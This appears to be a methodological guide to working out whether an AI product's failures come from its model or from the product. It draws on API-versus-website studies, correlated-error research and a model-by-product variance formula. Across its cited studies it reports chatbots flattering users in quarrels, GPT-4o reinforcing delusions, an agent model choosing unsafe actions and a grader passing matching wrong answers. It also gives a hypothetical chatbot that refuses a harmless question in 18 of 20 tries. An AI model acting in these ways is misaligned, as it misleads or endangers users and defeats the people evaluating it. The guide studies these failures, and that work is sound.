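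Which products belong in the same group depends on the failure under investigation. Chat & Ask AI and a dog-breed identifier may both use Firebase, which would matter if both exposed users' data but not if both invented facts. For a sudden drop in quality, all products that use the model developer's own servers belong in one group, no matter who made them. Testing them on a later day, or through another access route, can separate them again.

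News reports often make it hard to tell which products to group together. SC Media's *Users' personal data leaked by popular AI photo apps* describes the same Firebase fault in three apps, one each for identifying insects, dogs and spiders. The apps' names are so similar that an investigator should check for a common maker before counting them as three separate cases. TechRadar's *Top Android AI photo and video editor* reports a leak from another app linked to Codeway, so that story and the one about Chat & Ask AI may both reflect one company's practices.

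## Comparing products built on the same model

After grouping products that share a vendor, a template or a source of documents, the investigator can run the product test by comparing products that use the same model but belong to different groups. If the bank's chatbot refuses a question in 18 of 20 tries and the tutor refuses it in 1 of 20, the model alone cannot explain the refusals, so something in the bank's product must contribute to them. If both products refuse 18 times, the model may still be the cause, but the question might be one that any model would refuse.

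Outsiders can rarely change one part of a company's product at a time, but they can compare a finished product's answers with those the developer's API, which adds as little as possible to the model, gives to the same questions. Most published comparisons work this way, usually with the developer's own chat website as the finished product. Other companies' products add their own instructions, documents and filters, so they may well differ more from the API than these websites do.

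### Making the comparison fair

Between March and May 2026, Wang and colleagues put the same questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both APIs and chat websites. Their design is a good one for smaller investigations to copy.

The questions have to be identical, which can be difficult. One website turned long pasted questions into file attachments, so the researchers' software typed them in. The researchers could not switch off Gemini's web search, so they began every Gemini question, on both routes, with a request not to use it. An investigator who wants to know what customers see should leave search on, but search could then be a cause of any difference.

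A new chat for each question is not enough if the product remembers earlier ones, so Wang and colleagues also turned off personalisation.

The researchers' software kept the tests close together by waiting until every session had its question ready, then submitting all the questions within seconds. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, show why the timing matters. They tested GPT-5 through an OpenAI API in October 2025 and compared the results with those of another project from August, which had used the same API address and the same 14 opening messages. In August the model had shown about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and in October the ratio was roughly the reverse. Anyone who had tested a product in August and the API in October could have blamed the product for a change in the model.

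Repeated runs show how much a single product's answers vary. Wang and colleagues asked each question five times. Two tries through the same API were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, and two tries on the same website 94.8% of the time. Two products that differ on one question in twenty, with a single try each, may therefore be behaving identically.

Links, headings and buttons can reveal that an answer came from a chat website, so they need to be removed before blind grading. Wang and colleagues reduced all the answers to plain text and graded both sets with the same automatic method. People who checked 1,280 of the graded answers agreed with 98.7% of the results.

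### What the website changes

The study covered seven systems: two versions of ChatGPT, three of Claude and two of Gemini. It used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. On average, accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than on the website, and all seven systems did better through the API. The size of the gap depended heavily on the type of question, as these averages across the seven systems show:

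| Benchmark | API | Chat website |
|---|---|---|
| Judging personal quarrels without simply siding with the user | 79.1% | 67.2% |
| Working out which person or thing a sentence refers to | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| Expert-level factual questions | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| Avoiding stereotypes about social groups | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| School mathematics | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| School science | 99.0% | 98.6% |

The quarrels come from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Each appears twice, once as posted and once rewritten so that the person asking is at fault. A system fails if it takes that person's side both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 27% of these pairs through the API and 56% on the website. About half of the website failures appeared only there, so an investigator who had seen only the website might have attributed all of the flattery to the model itself.

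Some averages are skewed by a single unusual system. About half of the gap in the second row comes from GPT 5.4 Thinking, which scored 94.0% through the API and 75.0% on the website. The direction of the gap also varies. GPT 5.3 Instant did clearly better on the website than through the API on two benchmarks, including the test of stereotypes.

To test whether system prompts might explain the differences between the websites and the API, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulating copies of the websites' prompts to their API requests for five of the systems. The API answers became less consistent from one try to the next, much like the websites' answers, but the average size of the accuracy gap, in either direction, only fell from 6.5 points to 6.4.

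That average conceals some large changes, as the quarrel test shows:

| System | API | API with copied prompt | Chat website |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 Thinking | 84.8% | 73.4% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Fast | 85.8% | 55.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.2% | 88.0% | 68.1% |

The copied prompt brought GPT 5.4 close to its website score, took Gemini well past its own, and moved Claude Opus further from its own. Instructions can have a large effect on this kind of failure, but adding a leaked prompt doesn't make the API behave the same as the product. The researchers also varied the randomness settings for four models on two benchmarks and found no significant difference in accuracy. Changing the amount of reasoning made a significant difference in only one of eight comparisons.

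The study can't establish that the software around the model causes the gap between API and website scores, because the API and the website may have run different versions of the model. Wang and colleagues matched each website to the API model with the closest name and documentation, but the companies do not reveal exactly which version answers on a website. A difference in version could be large enough to matter. Through the API alone, the scores of GPT 5.3 Instant and GPT 5.4 Instant differed by an average of 4.5 points per benchmark, more than the average gap between API and website.

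### Long conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-5

Some failures develop only over a conversation, so testing with single questions would miss them. Kirgis and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, 14 for each combination of model (GPT-4o or GPT-5) and route (the API or ChatGPT). Another AI model, Kimi K2, simulated a trusting user. Most conversations opened with signs of mania or a conspiracy theory.

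Two research assistants marked every reply for harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. They gave each instance 1 to 3 points for strength. The table shows average points per turn:

| | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, ChatGPT | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful behaviour | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
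| Helpful behaviour | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Referral to outside help (part of helpful behaviour) | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in ChatGPT, and it referred users to help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the API. The figure of 40 is imprecise because the API's referral score of 0.02 points per turn comes to only about six points across all 280 turns, so a few more referrals would have changed the ratio a lot. The difference in harmful behaviour is more reliable.

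With GPT-5 the pattern partly reversed, and the API gave more helpful replies than the website. The difference in harmful behaviour between the two was well within the margin of error. So the results do not support a general rule that either OpenAI's website or its API is safer.

According to OpenAI's documentation, the API model used for GPT-5 is the version currently running in ChatGPT, so the comparison should have held the model fixed. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI had announced a ChatGPT feature that might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, with no sign that it also applied to the API. If the feature was active during the tests, some replies recorded as GPT-4o's may have come from a different model. Any resulting difference would still be an effect of the product, because the routing is part of ChatGPT, but it would not show how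 GPT-4o behaves with different software around it.

The grading was also less rigorous than in the study by Wang and colleagues. A research assistant who copied messages in and out of ChatGPT also graded the replies, and so knew which ones came through ChatGPT. The two research assistants' total scores for each turn correlated at only 0.52. GPT-5 also graded the conversations, with the same overall results.

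### Asking whether the user is safe

The way a request reaches the model can also affect whether a user in danger gets help. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok an account of about 120 words from a distressed person who had fallen down stairs during a fight over perfume and had a bump on the forehead. Each model received it 30 times through an API, 30 times by voice in its app and 30 times as text in its app, for a total of 360 replies.

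None of the 120 API replies asked whether the person was safe or how badly they were hurt. In the apps, 49 of the 120 voice replies and 55 of the 120 text replies did. Every API reply and every app text reply told the person to get medical care, but fewer voice replies did: 25 of 30 for Claude, 25 of 30 for Gemini, 21 of 30 for GPT and 10 of 30 for Grok.

For three of the four developers, though, the API tests and the app used different models. For example, the API tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, while the app ran Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only Claude Sonnet 5 had the same name throughout. It asked about safety in 0 of 30 API replies, 22 of 30 voice replies and 23 of 30 text replies. This gap is weaker evidence that the product matters than it looks, because the inputs also differed. Claude's API does not accept sound, so the researchers sent a transcript with measurements of the speaker's pitch,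 pauses and loudness, which Claude may have treated as a document to analyse. The text typed into the app had no such measurements.

The GPT results have two smaller problems. The researchers used a version of ChatGPT meant for work tasks, and 8 of the 30 API replies hit a length limit, which could have cut off a closing question. The study also used only one story, so sending the same request thirty times shows how consistently a model responds to that story but not how it would respond to an overdose or a threat of violence.

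A product also determines what the model has to do with the information it receives. In a content-review tool, the model gives a verdict, while in an agent it chooses the next action. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared these two uses with 300 pairs of situations. The situations in each pair differed only in one fact that made a proposed action safe or unsafe, such as whether company policy allowed a file to leave the company. The researchers asked six models either to decide whether the action should be allowed or blocked, or to carry on with the task.

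All six models responded less to the safety fact when they had to act than when they had to judge. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small Chinese model, was the extreme case. It blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions and only 0.6% of the safe ones when asked for a verdict, but chose the unsafe action 98.3% of the time when asked to continue. For Qwen3.8-27B, the safety fact had an effect of 73.2 points on judgments and 42.0 points on actions, so it still influenced the model's actions considerably.

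A review tool and an agent built on GLM could therefore look as if they ran on different models. Chen and colleagues compared ways of asking but did not test finished products. They recorded only the model's first response, before any action took place, and a real agent might stop later or have a check that catches the mistake. Sending two products the same words is not enough to compare them if one product prompts its model for an opinion and the other prompts it to act.

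### Copilot and ChatGPT before the 2026 midterms

Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT seem well suited to this comparison because Microsoft built Copilot on OpenAI's models. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR on a study of seven chatbots that the consultancy Dewey Square Group conducted for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), Copilot gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in four, ChatGPT on one in ten and Claude on one in three. Across all seven chatbots, the rate in October was 13.9%, and 5.9% of answers contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

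The comparison holds the model fixed only if Copilot and ChatGPT were using the same one. Microsoft has added Anthropic's models to some versions of Copilot and has also trained its own, and it is unclear which model answered the voting questions. Copilot's error rate is closer to Claude's than to ChatGPT's, but that doesn't show which model Copilot used, because two products can have similar error rates for different reasons. Until the model is known, the gap between one in four and one in ten is evidence that the two products differ, but the cause is unknown.

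Even with the same model, the number of answers would matter. If each product had answered 40 questions, the rates would mean 10 errors against 4, a difference that could easily be luck. If each had answered 400, there would be 100 errors against 40, and luck would be a very unlikely explanation.

The study may allow a better comparison, because three of its seven chatbots (Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews) belong to Google and presumably run on versions of its Gemini model. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the four other than Claude, Copilot and ChatGPT, which include Google's three, averaged an error rate of about 7%. An investigator could ask Google which versions the three products used, and then check whether they failed on the same questions.

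Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. If it did so without changing the model, asking the October questions again would show how much of the error the product could prevent. Testers would have to check the new answers against what was correct in October, because deadlines pass and polling places change.

### The argument over testing through APIs

Anthropic said in response to the study that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, the API. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on Claude's website.

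Anthropic's explanation is plausible. In Anthropic's own tests before the midterms, which used more than 600 questions about candidates, dates and voting procedures, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web on 92% of the questions and Sonnet 4.6 on 95%. Through an API, a model normally has no search tool unless the product's developer adds one. Without it, the model has to answer from its training data, which may be too old to include the current registration deadline. In one case, Claude gave deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

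But if the website gave comparable results for the same questions at about the same time, missing safeguards explain little of Claude's error rate. Anthropic's figures don't contradict this, because they measure how often the models searched, not how often they answered correctly.

Meta had made a stronger version of the same objection in 2024. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* described a test in which election officials and other experts rated the answers that five models gave through APIs to 26 questions. Most of the raters judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. One wrong answer, from Meta's Llama 2, was that Californians could vote by text message. A Meta spokesman called the analysis "meaningless" because Llama 2 was a model for developers, and the public would use a different product, Meta AI. He said that when Meta put the same questions to Meta AI, most of the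 answers directed users to official sources.

Proof News had already acknowledged that chat websites might answer differently, but argued that developers build apps on these APIs, so voters may get answers from the models without knowing it. Web-based chatbots such as Poe were already using Llama 2. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* adds that APIs are one of the most meaningful ways to compare commercial systems. Proof News also recorded the exact model versions and sent each question to all five models at once, which would have been difficult through five chat websites.

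The two sides were arguing about different claims. Meta was right that an API test cannot show what Meta AI told voters. But anyone looking for an inherited failure needs to know what a deployer receives from the model before adding safeguards, and an API test can show that. The test was therefore meaningful, as long as nobody presented its 51% as the error rate of chatbots that the public uses.

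The following month, Proof News tested four consumer chatbots on six of the questions and reported the results in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta AI answered every question with a link to a US government website, and Gemini kept suggesting a Google search. Unlike the answers from their APIs, these stock replies contained no errors, though they weren't very informative.

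ChatGPT and Claude also gave some better answers than the APIs had. Through the API, GPT-4 had said that a voter could wear a MAGA hat to the polls in Texas, while the free version of ChatGPT correctly said that Texas bans people near a polling place from wearing clothing that promotes a candidate. However, the free version ran GPT-3.5, and the Claude website ran Claude 3 Sonnet instead of the Claude 2 used in the first test, so neither comparison used the same model in both tests. Proof News had also given the companies these six questions a month earlier, so they had time to correct the answers.

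### A hidden defect is still there

A product can avoid a failure that the bare model shows while the flaw remains in the model. Meta AI linked to a government website, but Llama 2 would still have been just as likely to make up a way of voting in any app that sent it the question without such a safeguard.

Suppose two products are built on a model that gives a wrong deadline in 30% of its answers. One has a filter that stops nine out of ten wrong answers, and the other has no filter. Users will see a wrong deadline 3% of the time in the first product and 30% of the time in the second. It would be fair to criticise the second product's maker for leaving out the filter, but both products contain the same defect. If the first product's filter works only in English, its Spanish-speaking users will also see a wrong deadline 30% of the time.

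AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* reports that the organisation's research ahead of the 2024 German state elections led to more reliable safeguards against election misinformation in Copilot's German answers. Such a change may not improve the model's answers in other languages or other products.

Kirgis and colleagues may have seen a defect come back during the conversations they ran. At the start, GPT-4o reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation much less in ChatGPT than through the API. The difference shrank as the conversations went on and was gone after about 15 turns. One research assistant noted that ChatGPT calmed the user and recommended professional help in the first few turns, then began to escalate rapidly after about the seventh. This would happen if something in ChatGPT restrained the model only for a while, but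 the study did not test that explanation.

If the model answers correctly through the API but the product fails, the product may have introduced the fault, for instance with an outdated document. It may also have exposed a weakness in the model that the API test didn't trigger, such as difficulty with long instructions. If the deployer will share the product's instructions and documents, the investigator can check by sending them to the API along with the question. If the failure then appears, the next step is to remove them one at a time.

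## Comparing with products built on other models

When the bank's chatbot and the tutor both refuse a question in 18 of 20 tries, their shared model may be the cause. The most informative comparison is to put the same question to products built on rival models. If those also refuse it 18 times in 20, the cause is not limited to one model.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), for example, describes an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine models. At least 62% of the programs had security flaws, and the models differed only slightly and made much the same mistakes. Someone who tested just one of the models could have correctly reported a serious defect in it, but advising its customers to switch to one of the other eight would have achieved very little.

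### Four possible outcomes

Suppose a failure has turned up in one product. The investigator tests other products that use the same model, then products that use rival models:

| Other products on this model | Products on rival models | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Do not fail | A cause specific to this model, unless its products also share a vendor, a setting or servers |
| Fail | Fail | A wider cause, such as common training text, similar training methods, a hard task or a shared integration pattern |
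| Do not fail | Fail | A weakness of the rivals that this model lacks, so the original failure probably came from the product |
| Do not fail | Do not fail | A cause in the original product, such as its instructions or documents, or a temporary fault that has gone |

If products built on other models fail in the same way, the products that share a model may still have inherited the failure from it. But the model's developer has not done anything unusual, and a deployer who changes models will probably still have the problem.

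Products usually fail in some tries and not others, so the comparison is between failure rates. If products built on model A refuse a harmless question in 60% of tries and products built on rival models refuse it in 40%, only the 20-point difference is evidence of something peculiar to model A. The investigator should report both rates and test rivals from several developers, since any single rival may happen to have the same flaw.

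### How often rival models give the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using data from two leaderboards that rank models by their answers to standard questions. On Stanford's HELM leaderboard, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, which covered 349 models and where most questions had ten options, two models that were both wrong chose the same option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

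These figures give a baseline for judging how often two products on the same model make matching errors. On questions like HELM's, two different models give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both are wrong. If two products on the same model do so 70% of the time, only the extra 10 points suggest a cause specific to that model.

Kim and colleagues also estimated what raises agreement, holding fixed the other features they measured. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13.5 points more often than two average models did. Two highly accurate models from competing companies may therefore share more of their mistakes than two less accurate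 models from the same company. For a fair comparison, the rivals should be about as accurate as the model under investigation, because weaker rivals would share fewer of its mistakes and make those mistakes look more distinctive than they are.

Products from competing companies may be built on the same or related models. On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 97% for two Llama models known to be related. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking Google's model to Writer's. An investigator should therefore identify the models behind the comparison products as carefully as the model behind the product that failed.

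Shared mistakes also affect grading. Investigators often use an AI model to grade large numbers of answers. When Kim and colleagues tested this, the grader passed wrong answers that matched its own. Models less accurate than the grader therefore looked better than they were, and some of the largest overestimates were for models from the grader's own developer. A grader from the developer under investigation could hide the failures the investigator is looking for.

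Some of the agreement on the leaderboards arises because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, which shares an author with the study by Kim and colleagues, reanalysed both leaderboards, allowing each answer option its own difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. Clusters of similar models remained on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and they matched shared contributors and model families more closely than skill in particular subjects.

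For HELM, the result depended on which models the analysis included. No connection appeared with only OpenAI's models, but one emerged as the researchers added models from other developers. This is a good reason to include a variety of rivals.

### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Forecasts allow finer comparisons than multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events from the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. The error on each question was the model's probability minus the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not).

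The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. It was 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. The average correlation barely changed when Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Spiro gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range for human forecasters and concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

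That conclusion is probably too strong, because part of the correlation comes from the scoring method. If two forecasters answer 50% to every question, both have an error of +0.5 whenever the event does not happen and −0.5 whenever it does. Their errors correlate perfectly, even though all they share is a lack of knowledge. All three models overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a common bias.

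Spiro did not measure how closely one model's errors match from run to run. Without that figure, nobody can tell from this study whether two products built on GPT-4o would share many more errors than one built on GPT-4o and another built on Claude.

### Measuring the excess within one model

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) studies markets in which AI agents bet on the right answer. These markets work well only if the agents make different mistakes. The researchers tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B) on questions with one right and one wrong answer. The errors of two agents running the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for agents running different models.

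The survey statisticians' formula for grouped products also converts these correlations into an effective number of independent agents, if all the agents count as a single group:

**effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)**

Here N is the number of agents and r is the correlation between their errors. For ten agents on the same model:

10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 ÷ 7.12 ≈ 1.4

Ten copies of one model thus count as about 1.4 independent agents. Adding more copies hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r, which is about 1.5 here. Ten agents with a correlation of 0.40 would count as about 2.2.

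The most useful number for an investigator is the difference between the correlation for agents on the same model and the correlation for agents on different models, 0.68 − 0.40 = 0.28. A shared model isn't needed to explain the first 0.40, so the excess of 0.28 is the evidence for a cause specific to the model. The excess ranges from 0.19 for two Llama agents, which had a correlation of 0.59, to 0.44 for two Mistral agents, which had a correlation of 0.83.

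The way a deployer sets up the model can change the excess too. When Begin and colleagues raised the setting that controls Llama's randomness, the correlation between copies fell from 0.85 to 0.54, so both sides of a comparison need the same setting. When they gave ten Llama agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, close to the figure for different models. Two products built on the same model but with very different system prompts may therefore share only a few more errors than products built on rival models.

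The exact values apply only to small models and to questions with a single wrong answer. The questions also came from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, and many models may have learned those misconceptions from the same web pages.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers faced the same problem before language models existed. In the 1970s, computer scientists proposed that several teams should write the same critical program separately, and that the system should act on the answer most of the programs gave. This method, known as N-version programming, relies on the teams making different mistakes.

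John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in 1986. They had 27 students at two universities each write, separately, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. All 27 programs passed 200 preliminary tests, and the researchers then ran each one on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later analysis traced most of these shared failures to a few kinds of mistake, many of them in geometry. All the students used the programming language Pascal, so someone who looked only at the shared failures might have blamed the language.

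Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI in place of the students. Using five coding tools, they gave the original specification to 23 models and asked each for one version in Pascal, one in Python and one in Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 preliminary tests and went on to a million random cases. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of those cases, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent.

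Nearly all of this overlap probably comes from one mistake. Of the 48 programs, 27 never failed. Among the other 21, Ron and colleagues found 121 pairs that failed on exactly the same cases. That total is possible only if 16 programs failed identically, which makes 120 pairs, and two others matched each other.

The most common error was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the circle through all three has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 can contain them. The programs would wrongly report that they do not fit in a circle of radius 6.

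The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs from several tools, so neither Pascal nor any single model can be the whole cause. But none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex tool ever failed. Programs by Gemini 3.1 Pro failed for a different reason, a comparison of angles that the specification had left ambiguous. That failure might be specific to the model, but there are too few programs to be sure.

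Of the 52 pairs of programs from the same tool, 34 (65%) had identical failures, compared with 87 of the 158 pairs (55%) from different tools. Most of the tools ran only one developer's models, so this roughly compares programs within and between developers. The difference is only 10 percentage points, and it is uncertain because the same 16 programs account for almost all the matching pairs.

Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer from each group. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group, and the highest number fell from 10,469 to 419. Voting removed mistakes that only one program made, but not mistakes that two of the three shared.

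In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) compared programs written by 12 models for 224 programming problems. Programs by different models failed the same tests more often than chance predicts, and programs by the same model did so even more often. The gap between the two roughly doubled on extreme inputs, such as the largest size that a problem allows. An investigator looking for a fault specific to one model should therefore include unusual questions as well as ordinary ones. Voting among five programs from more than one model achieved 44% of the improvement that would have been possible if their failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, voting achieved 24%.

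Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that accurate models agree more. Both results can be true because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues checked whether two models gave the same wrong answer, using only questions that both got wrong. Nogueira and colleagues checked whether two programs failed the same tests, regardless of what wrong output they produced. Strong models may rarely fail together but tend to give the same wrong answer when they do.

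### Why rival models fail alike

The simplest explanation for a failure shared by products built on different models is that developers train their models on much the same public text. Ghanem points out that buying from a different vendor does little to avoid this. A model may also have been trained on a rival model's answers, or the two may share a base model. An investigator can test for a common source by searching for the wrong answer in web pages and books older than the models.

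Spiro offers some indirect evidence that models learn their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's release, human forecasters were too optimistic or pessimistic about much the same subjects as the models later were, with a correlation of 0.87. But that correlation is based on only five subject areas, so it could easily be due to chance.

Developers also use similar methods to train models on people's preferences. One is direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of answers to make a model favour the preferred one. Begin and colleagues tested it by comparing versions of Tulu 3, an open model, from before and after this training. The correlation between the errors of two copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 for the small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 for the large one. This is good evidence that preference training makes copies of one model more alike, but it doesn't show that rival models become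 more alike, because the researchers compared only copies of the same version. Someone could test that by measuring how often open models from two developers fail together before and after this training.

The task may be so hard or ambiguous that anyone would be likely to get it wrong. The students of 1986 had no AI model in common, yet they also made mistakes in geometry. An investigator can therefore give the failed questions to a few competent people. If they make the same mistake, the investigator should examine the question or the specification before examining any model.

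Products built on different models may also share an integration pattern. For example, one vendor might offer customers a choice of Claude or GPT and send both models the same faulty instructions. Testing the models through their APIs without those instructions would help show whether the instructions are causing the failure.

### How different rival models remain

Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, tested 50 models on six prediction tasks with four versions of the prompt. The models resembled one another, but they rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt produced some variety in the results even with a single model.

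Kim and colleagues got a more discouraging result when they simulated up to 20 employers filling the same job. Each employer used a randomly chosen model to rank the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 employers, about 20% of the applicants received no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked at random, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. But random choice is a poor standard, because employers filling the same job ought to agree to some extent about who is unsuitable. The simulation cannot show how many of the 20% were rejected because of a mistake that the models shared.

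Some pairs of models are also much more independent than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much each pair's answers had in common using compression software, which saves space by reusing patterns, so similar answers take up less space when compressed together. They then corrected for similarities that came only from how often each character appeared.

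The researchers next measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer on ten separate sets of test questions, using a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167, about twice the 0.086 average for the least similar. Similarity in the meaning of the answers made almost no difference. Pairs with more similar patterns tended to share more wrong answers on all ten sets, though the link was clearly distinguishable from zero on only four.

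Even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more often than chance predicts. Some of this agreement may come from hard questions, which both models tend to get wrong. Tieman and Markou accounted for tempting wrong answers but not for this effect. They also compared existing models without testing whether a group chosen for its variety would fail together less often.

The result still matters for the choice of rivals. If an investigator compares model A only with closely similar models, those models will probably share its failure, and a defect peculiar to that family will look like a problem with all AI models. It is safer to include at least one rival from another developer, with noticeably different patterns in its everyday answers, and to report the results for each rival separately.

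## Dividing the variation between model and product

Comparing a model's API with its chat website changes the product but keeps the model the same, while switching to a rival's product usually changes both. An investigator who can run every model in every product can make all of these comparisons with one set of tests. Statisticians call this a crossed design. For example, running two models in both the bank's chatbot and the tutor gives four combinations, which all answer the same questions.

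Outsiders can rarely swap the model inside a company's product, so researchers mostly test scaffolds instead. A scaffold (some papers call it a harness) is the software around a model that splits tasks, calls tools and assembles answers. Many scaffolds work with models from several developers. These tests don't cover what else a deployer adds, such as its own documents and filters. A vendor that lets customers choose between models could run the same tests on real products.

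### The formula

In a crossed design, the failure rate in any one run is the sum of five terms:

**failure rate = overall mean + model effect + product effect + interaction + chance**

- The overall mean is the average failure rate across all combinations.
- The model effect is the model's average failure rate across all products, minus the overall mean.
- The product effect is the product's average failure rate across all models, minus the overall mean.
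- The interaction is the amount by which a combination's average failure rate differs from the sum of the first three terms. It is zero everywhere if switching models changes the failure rate by the same number of points in every product.
- Chance is the difference between one run and the average of all runs of the same combination.

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, apply this formula to the scores of AI agents on medical tasks. To compare the terms, they square each effect and add up the squares over all runs. If every combination of model and product has the same number of runs, the sums for the model, the product, the interaction and chance add up to the total squared deviation from the overall mean, so each sum can be given as a share of that total. Each combination needs at least two runs, because with only one, chance and the interaction can't be separated.

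### A worked example

Suppose the investigator has run two models in two products so many times that chance hardly matters:

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 6% | 18% |
| Model B | 20% | 4% | 12% |
| Average | 25% | 5% | 15% |

The overall mean is 15%. Model A averages 18%, so its effect is +3 points, and model B's is −3. The product effects are +10 and −10. For model A in product 1, the first three terms add up to 15 + 3 + 10 = 28%. The actual rate is 30%, so the interaction is +2 points. In the other three combinations it is also 2 points in one direction or the other. The squares over the four combinations are:

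- Model: 4 × 3² = 36, or 8% of the total
- Product: 4 × 10² = 400, or 88%
- Interaction: 4 × 2² = 16, or 4%

An investigator would be right to look at product 1 first, but squaring exaggerates how much larger the product effect is than the model effect. It is about three times as large in percentage points and about eleven times as large when both are squared.

The shares also can't explain the gap between two particular products. Suppose product 1 uses model A and fails 30% of the time, while product 2 uses model B and fails 4% of the time. Starting from 4%, switching to model A first adds 2 points, and then switching to product 1 adds 24. In the opposite order, switching the product adds 16 points and switching the model adds 10. Because the model and product interact, the model accounts for either 2 or 10 of the 26 points, depending on the order.

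Whether there is an interaction depends on the scale. Model A fails one and a half times as often as model B in both products (30 ÷ 20 and 6 ÷ 4), so there is no interaction on a ratio scale. Product 2 would have these same rates if it were product 1 with a filter that stops four-fifths of bad answers from either model, yet 4% of the variation would still count as interaction in percentage points. Percentage points are better for counting how many users a switch would protect, and ratios are better for testing whether a product affects two models differently.

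### Six models in three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models from February 2026, each through its plain API and in three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, lets the model reason in steps and use simple tools. In the second, a copy of the same model criticises the first answer, which the model may then revise. The third, map-reduce, splits the question into parts and combines the answers.

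Four benchmarks measured social bias, belief in popular misconceptions, wrong decisions about when to refuse, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with an opinion because the user holds it. Gringras analysed 60,112 scored answers and split the variation among them:

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Interaction of model and benchmark | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Interaction of scaffold and benchmark | 1.5% |
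| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Interaction of model and scaffold | 0.5% |
| Everything else | 77.6% |

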